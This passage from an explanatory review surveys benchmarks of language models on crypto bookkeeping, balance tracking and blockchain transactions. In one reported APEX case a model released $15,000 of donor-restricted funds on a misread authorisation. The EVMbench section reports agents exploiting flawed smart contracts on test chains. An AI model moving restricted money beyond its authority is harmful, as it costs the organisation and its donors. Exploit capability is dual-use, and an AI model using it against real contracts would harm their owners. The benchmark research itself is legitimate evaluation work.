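Newer models seem to have the opposite weakness. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) asked 12 models to reconstruct the journal entries that seven organisations had recorded for 118 cryptocurrency transactions. The models, which included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, ran at their highest reasoning settings, could use a command line, and attempted each task three times.

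In the best of the three attempts, the amounts matched the recorded entry in 97.8% of cases on average, but the deciding account, which depends on the main accounting judgment, was right in only 56.3%. Over all 4,248 attempts, the models got an amount wrong 198 times and the deciding account wrong 1,997 times.

For example, suppose 1,000 tokens worth one dollar each arrive in a company's wallet. The debit of 1,000 goes to the wallet. The credit could be profit from either of two trading strategies, or a debt to a sister company. The amount is 1,000 in each case, but to find the right account, the model may have to work out who owns the sending wallet, what the receiving wallet is for, and how the company recorded similar payments before. Half of the tasks list at least 569 accounts to choose from.

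These results are compatible with those of Tumpati and colleagues, because the amounts here are much easier to get right. Each task consists of a single transaction, so the model never has to add up a series of entries or carry a balance forward. The prompt gives the quantity of tokens and their value in ordinary money. The 118 correct answers contain only 246 lines in total, so most consist of one debit and one credit, usually for the same amount. When an entry needs a calculation, such as the profit on a sale, the model can do it on the command line.

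Choosing an account was easier in FinBalance, where all businesses followed one set of rules and Gemini made few such mistakes. Both tests require correct entries, but the main difficulty in FinBalance is getting the totals right, while in the other test it is choosing the account, so a model that did well on only one could still keep inaccurate books.

Choosing the wrong account doesn't always change the balance sheet. If the company credits the 1,000 to the wrong trading strategy, its total equity is unaffected. If it records a debt to the sister company as profit, its liabilities are 1,000 too low and its equity 1,000 too high. The sheet still balances, and replaying the ledger gives the same totals. Someone has to compare the entry with the evidence to find either mistake.

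The 56.3% measures agreement with an organisation's own records, which nobody audited for the benchmark, so some of the answers that differ may be defensible accounting. Khattab and colleagues work for Entendre Finance, which sells crypto accounting software, according to Entendre's *Platform overview*, so they have a commercial interest in the results of such tests. They released their grading software and a version of the tasks with changed names, dates and amounts, but not the original tasks.

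### Errors that spread through later results

Models make fewer arithmetic mistakes when they can use a calculator or a programming language, but they can still lose a result they have already worked out. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks from the month-end closing of a company's books and let them run code and use spreadsheets and accounting software. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, but no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. The researchers selected tasks that earlier models found hard, so these scores probably understate how models would do on ordinary bookkeeping.

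They also classified 74 failures of the three best models, none of which came from misusing a tool. In seven, the model had worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it, much as the model in the shop example does with its rent entry. More often, the model used the wrong source or made a poor accounting judgment. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted, because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission.

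In real books, one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so mistakes can accumulate. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes an early test by Penrose, in which models kept one year of a real software company's books. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those that human accountants calculated. Later in the year, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Those models are now out of date, but a more recent test of data analysis shows a similar decline in accuracy.

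*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 data analyses of about 33 requests each. The models wrote Python code in a notebook that kept all variables between requests, so software did the arithmetic and stored the numbers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% of the requests correctly. The models' average accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of an analysis.

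Later requests also tend to depend on more earlier results, so part of this fall may reflect harder questions. Xu and colleagues had another model classify 3,207 wrong answers and checked samples by hand. Between 52% and 69% of the errors, depending on the model, came from mishandling the history of the analysis. In the largest group, the step itself was correct but started from a wrong earlier result, like the second trade in the faulty pool run. Forgetting earlier information was less common.

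The models also had trouble keeping different versions of a result apart. They correctly answered 44% of requests that introduced a new definition or result, 32% of those that changed an existing one for the rest of the analysis, 29% of those that made a change only for the current question, and 22% of those that went back to an earlier version. Accountants face similar requests, such as recalculating last quarter's profit with the old exchange rate without changing the current books.

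Xu and colleagues also tried deleting all stored variables partway through an analysis while keeping the conversation available. For GPT-5.4, this slightly improved later answers in analyses that had gone badly without the deletion, and considerably worsened them in those that had gone well. The researchers suggest that the deletion removes corrupted results in the bad cases and useful ones in the good cases. But they sorted the analyses by how well the uninterrupted run had gone. Some runs go unusually badly or well by luck, and a repeat of those would tend to land closer to the average even without the deletion. A second uninterrupted run of each analysis would show how much of the change the deletion caused.

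## Running transactions instead of simulating them

A model that can run each transaction as it goes can read the true balances after every step, whereas ledger replay gives it the totals only after it has written every entry. The blockchain stores the new state, and the contract does the division exactly, so several copies of a model don't need to vote on the result. The model still has to choose and order the operations, give each amount in the right unit, and identify which of the returned numbers the next step needs.

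### Swapping half a balance and depositing the proceeds

Suppose the trader from the first pool example, who holds 500 A and 500 B, asks a model to swap half of the A for B and deposit the proceeds in a savings contract. The pool again holds 1,000 of each token and charges no fee. An account's owner has to approve the amount before a contract can take tokens from it, so the request takes four transactions and two readings.

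| Step | Amount | Where the amount comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Read both balances | | The blockchain returns 500 A and 500 B |
| Approve the pool | 250 A | Half of 500 |
| Swap | 250 A for at least 198 B | The approved amount, and the quoted payout of 200 B minus 1% |
| Read the B balance | | The blockchain returns 700 B |
| Approve the savings contract | 200 B | 700 minus the 500 from before the swap |
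| Deposit | 200 B | The approved amount |

The model only has to halve one number, take 1% off another and subtract, but it has to keep track of the 500 B from the first reading. If it reads the B balance only after the swap, it gets 700 and can't tell how much came from the swap unless it finds the payout in the transaction's receipt. Approving and depositing either 700 B or 250 B would succeed, but 700 B would empty the account of B, and 250 B would include 50 that the trader wanted to keep.

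Ordering mistakes are usually less harmful, because a swap without an approval fails. Unit mistakes can either fail or go through with the wrong amount. If token B has 6 decimals, each unit is a millionth of a token, so 200 B is 200,000,000 units. A model that assumes the usual 18 decimals would try to deposit a trillion times too much, which fails. The opposite mistake, using 6 decimals for a token that has 18, would go through and deposit almost nothing.

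### Requests that become scripts

*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 107 tasks of this kind. The transactions ran on a fork, or private copy, of BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum. Of the tasks, 62 need only a single action, and the other 45 are workflows of two to six steps. The model writes a short script that produces a transaction, and software signs and runs the transaction and checks the resulting state. The amounts change from round to round, so memorising answers doesn't help.

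One task is to transfer 15% of the account's BNB, the blockchain's own coin. A correct script reads the balance when it runs, multiplies it by 15 and divides by 100, so the model doesn't need the balance to write the script. Success is evidence that the model can turn a request into a formula, but not that it can track a balance.

Some weaker models treat "15%" as 15 BNB. The code runs, and only the amount is wrong. The test could have missed this error because the researchers put 100 BNB in the account, and 15% of that is 15 BNB. Presumably the set-up had already spent some of the coins, so the two amounts differed.

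A single action typically earns 30 points for a successful transaction, 20 each for the right contract and function, and 30 for the right change in state. A workflow earns 100 points, less a deduction for extra steps, if the final state is right, and nothing otherwise. The table gives averages over five rounds.

| Model | Single actions passed, of 62 | Workflows passed, of 45 | Workflow points, of 4,500 |
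|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 3,958 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.6 | 37.6 | 3,561 |
| GPT-5 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 3,646 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.6 | 38.2 | 3,638 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.8 | 13.0 | 2,367 |
| Devstral 2512 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 21 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 91% of the workflows but only 56% of the single actions. The conditions differ, so these scores don't show that several steps are easier than one. For a single action, the model writes one script and never sees the result. In a workflow, it plans first, sees the result of each transaction, can read balances, and can retry a failed step. The single actions also include some unusual operations.

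The deduction for extra steps also applies to balance readings. If a workflow needs three steps and the model also reads a balance to be safe, its score drops from 100 to 75. With real money, the extra reading would often be sensible.

The figures for the weaker models are not quite consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 13 workflows, which should have earned it at most 1,300 points, but it scored 2,367. Some workflows counted as failures must have earned points, so it's unclear how far behind these models are.

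Yang and colleagues also sorted all 10,700 runs by outcome. In 18.0%, the code failed to run or had the wrong format. These make up just over half of the runs that scored zero. In another 4.6%, the blockchain rejected the transaction, which can happen because of a wrong amount, a missing approval or a mistake in the code. Another 11.1% failed for other reasons. The remaining runs earned points and had the expected amounts, apart from negligible rounding differences. But only about 41% of all runs passed, so many runs with the expected amounts must have failed some other check.

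Devstral collapsed because its code repeatedly left out a required library or used the wrong structure in workflows. Among the middle-ranking models, most failed workflows started well and went wrong at a later step. For example, one model correctly swapped coins and put both tokens into a pool, but then tried to deposit its pool shares in the wrong rewards contract.

### Requests that become a single answer

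In EVM-QuestBench, a script can look up a balance and convert units with a library. In *INTENT2TX* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model can't run anything or read any balances before it answers. It gets a request and a list of common addresses, and has to write out the contract, the function and every value directly. To send 4.399312393802940721 tokens, for example, it must write 4399312393802940721.

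The researchers took real Ethereum transactions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a request that each one might have fulfilled. The resulting dataset has 29,921 single transactions and 1,575 sequences. They tested 16 models with and without three similar examples in the prompt. For the single transactions, they also ran the models' answers on a fork and checked whether the changes in state were within 1% of those made by the original transaction.

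| Model | Examples in the prompt | Matches the original transaction | Runs | Runs and gives the right state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 1% | 51.3% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Three | 41% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 6% | 61.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Three | 39% | 74.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0% | 22.1% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three | 19% | 50.5% | 49.2% |

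Comparing the text of the models' answers with the original transactions makes the models look far worse than they are, because an exact match requires details that the request may not contain, such as the deadline for a trade. In one example, the request is to send 15,107,747.49 tokens, but the original transaction gives the amount to 18 decimal places. Claude Opus 4.5 mistakenly dropped the .49, but even a perfect conversion of the request would not have matched.

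At least one request seems to contain a unit error. It specifies a minimum of 153.71 million tokens, while the minimum in the original transaction is 1,537 million if the token has the usual 18 decimals. Checking the final balances can't detect this kind of error as long as the trade goes through, because the minimum protects the trader only when the price moves.

Pan and colleagues write that many transactions run but produce the wrong state, though this seems fairly rare in their figures. Across all models and both settings, the share of transactions that run is 1 to 8 percentage points higher than the share that produce the right state, while at least a quarter don't run. The silent errors are more dangerous, though, because a failed transaction costs only a fee.

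The examples helped every model, but they may have revealed part of the answer. The researchers chose them mainly by overlap in contract and function names. If those names came from the correct transaction, the examples would often have contained the right contract and function.

Llama 3.1 8B made two kinds of mistake in one answer. It chose a function that buys tokens with ether when the user wanted to sell them, and it wrote 0.0158… in a field that accepts only whole numbers. The invalid number stops the transaction, so the mistaken purchase does not happen.

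The scores for sequences are averages over their steps, so they don't measure how often a model gets a whole sequence right. With examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of exact matches fell from 41% for single transactions to 29% per step in sequences. If steps succeeded independently, it would get both steps of a two-step request right only about 8% of the time. But without examples, sequences were no harder overall than single transactions. Many sequences may not require the model to carry a number from one step to the next, because they were built by joining transactions that the same user made within a short time. One sample request asks for two unrelated payments.

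Fine-tuning helped with familiar operations. Qwen3-14B's scores generally rose as the researchers trained it on more of the single transactions, up to 28,776. A version trained only on common operations, such as transfers and swaps, improved on some operations it hadn't been trained on but stayed weak or got worse on others.

### Tracing and running in the same system

The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show how much running the code helps. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a system that writes programs for contest problems. The model first lists inputs that could cause trouble, then plans and writes the program. It traces the code on a sample input without running it and corrects any errors it finds. It then writes tests, which software runs. Later versions of the program must pass every test that an earlier version failed.

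Nobody knows the right output for a new input in advance, so the tests check properties instead. A sorted list, for example, must contain the same items as the original. Tests for a token contract could check an invariant.

The researchers then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, using GPT-4o and 165 problems from the benchmark CodeContests.

| Version of the system | Problems solved |
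|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% |
| No collection of failed tests | 70.3% |
| The model reasons through the code instead of running the tests | 69.1% |
| The tests detect only crashes | 65.4% |
| No mental trace before the tests | 64.0% |
| No list of difficult inputs | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.4% |

The model solved 13 more problems when the tests were run than when it predicted their results. In one example, the model traces a faulty program for rotating a list and concludes that it works, but running the program reveals the error immediately.

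But removing the mental trace caused an even larger drop, of about 21 problems. This is surprising for a system whose motto is "don't imagine—execute". Perhaps the two steps find different errors. Running the code exposes only what the tests check, while a model reading through it may notice other mistakes. Real execution with tests that detect only crashes also did slightly worse than imagined execution. These weaker versions differ by only a few problems, so their order may be due to chance.

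GPT-4o is also an old model. With Grok-4.1-Fast, the complete system solved 98.2% of the problems, compared with 95.2% for an earlier system that relies on the model to trace code without running it. Real execution still seems to help, but these problems leave less room for improvement. Maimon and colleagues likewise found that real feedback had only a small advantage over simulated feedback when a trained model repaired its own code.

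### Knowing the balances but not what to do

A model can have full access to the true state and still fail because it doesn't know which transactions to run. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark built with the investment firm Paradigm from 117 serious flaws in smart contracts. Agents find the flaws, repair them, or carry out attacks on an isolated test blockchain. In the attack tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI says agents do best in the attack tasks because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying, whereas in the search tasks they sometimes stop after finding one flaw.

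The benchmark's original paper concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on repairs when a hint identified the faulty mechanism.

Peng, Wu and Zhou dispute that conclusion in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026). They tested more models and agent software on the same tasks, and on 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. The table gives the best score in each case, with the original figures as they cite them.

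| Test | Finding flaws | Carrying out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Same tasks, re-evaluation | 47.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 61.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| 22 new incidents | 65.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0% (five agents) |

On the new incidents, the agents often recognised the flaw, but none of their 110 exploit attempts made a profit. Finding the flaw can't have been the only obstacle in those cases. The agents had up to six hours per incident and could query the blockchain's state, but they typically spent most of that time reading code and checking the state without settling on a plan.

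However, the models' zero successes on the 22 incidents don't establish a general limit. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used a different collection of real attacks, and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 (55.8%) of the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. All three are older than the models that failed on the 22 incidents, so the choice of incidents or the test conditions probably explain much of the difference. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos Preview did better than every other model tested on an updated version of that collection.

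The scores for finding flaws are also somewhat uncertain. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of EVMbench and found that at least four of the flaws it lists as serious weren't valid, so an agent that correctly ignored them would lose points. OpenZeppelin audits contracts, and one of the three researchers behind the re-evaluation works for the security company BlockSec, so both have a commercial interest in how well agents do this work.

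### What a score with tools leaves open

A high score with tools is weak evidence that a model could track the balances unaided. In the swap request, a model that wrongly predicts a payout of 190 B can still deposit the correct 200, because it reads the balance after the swap. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a missing library and a wrong amount can both produce a score of zero. Pai and Xian could separate such causes in the MD5 experiment because they compared every call with a correct record.

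Researchers could measure unaided tracking on the same benchmarks by asking the model to predict the resulting balances before each transaction. Running the transaction would then provide the correct balances with almost no extra effort. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues asked for such predictions.

Tracking balances without running the code still matters when no test environment is available. A payment system may have no safe copy to test on, and a contract can't run yet if it calls another contract that hasn't been written. Whoever reviews the code then has to work out from reading it how the balances would change.

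A fork can also go out of date. Suppose the model tries the swap on a fork and gets 200 B, but another trader pays 100 A into the real pool before the real swap runs. The pool then holds 1,100 A and 910 B, and 250 A buys only 168 B. With a minimum of 198 B, the swap fails and the trader loses only the transaction fee. Without a minimum, the swap goes through, and a deposit of 200 B prepared in advance takes 32 B that the trader wanted to keep. The model can avoid this by reading the real balance after the swap, but it has to allow for a possible change in advance.

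Even with a perfect test environment, a model can't run every possible sequence of transactions. If a contract allows ten operations at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, even before varying the amounts. The model needs some idea of what each operation would do to choose which sequences to run. A rough prediction, such as which balance will fall, may be enough, since running the sequence gives the exact values.
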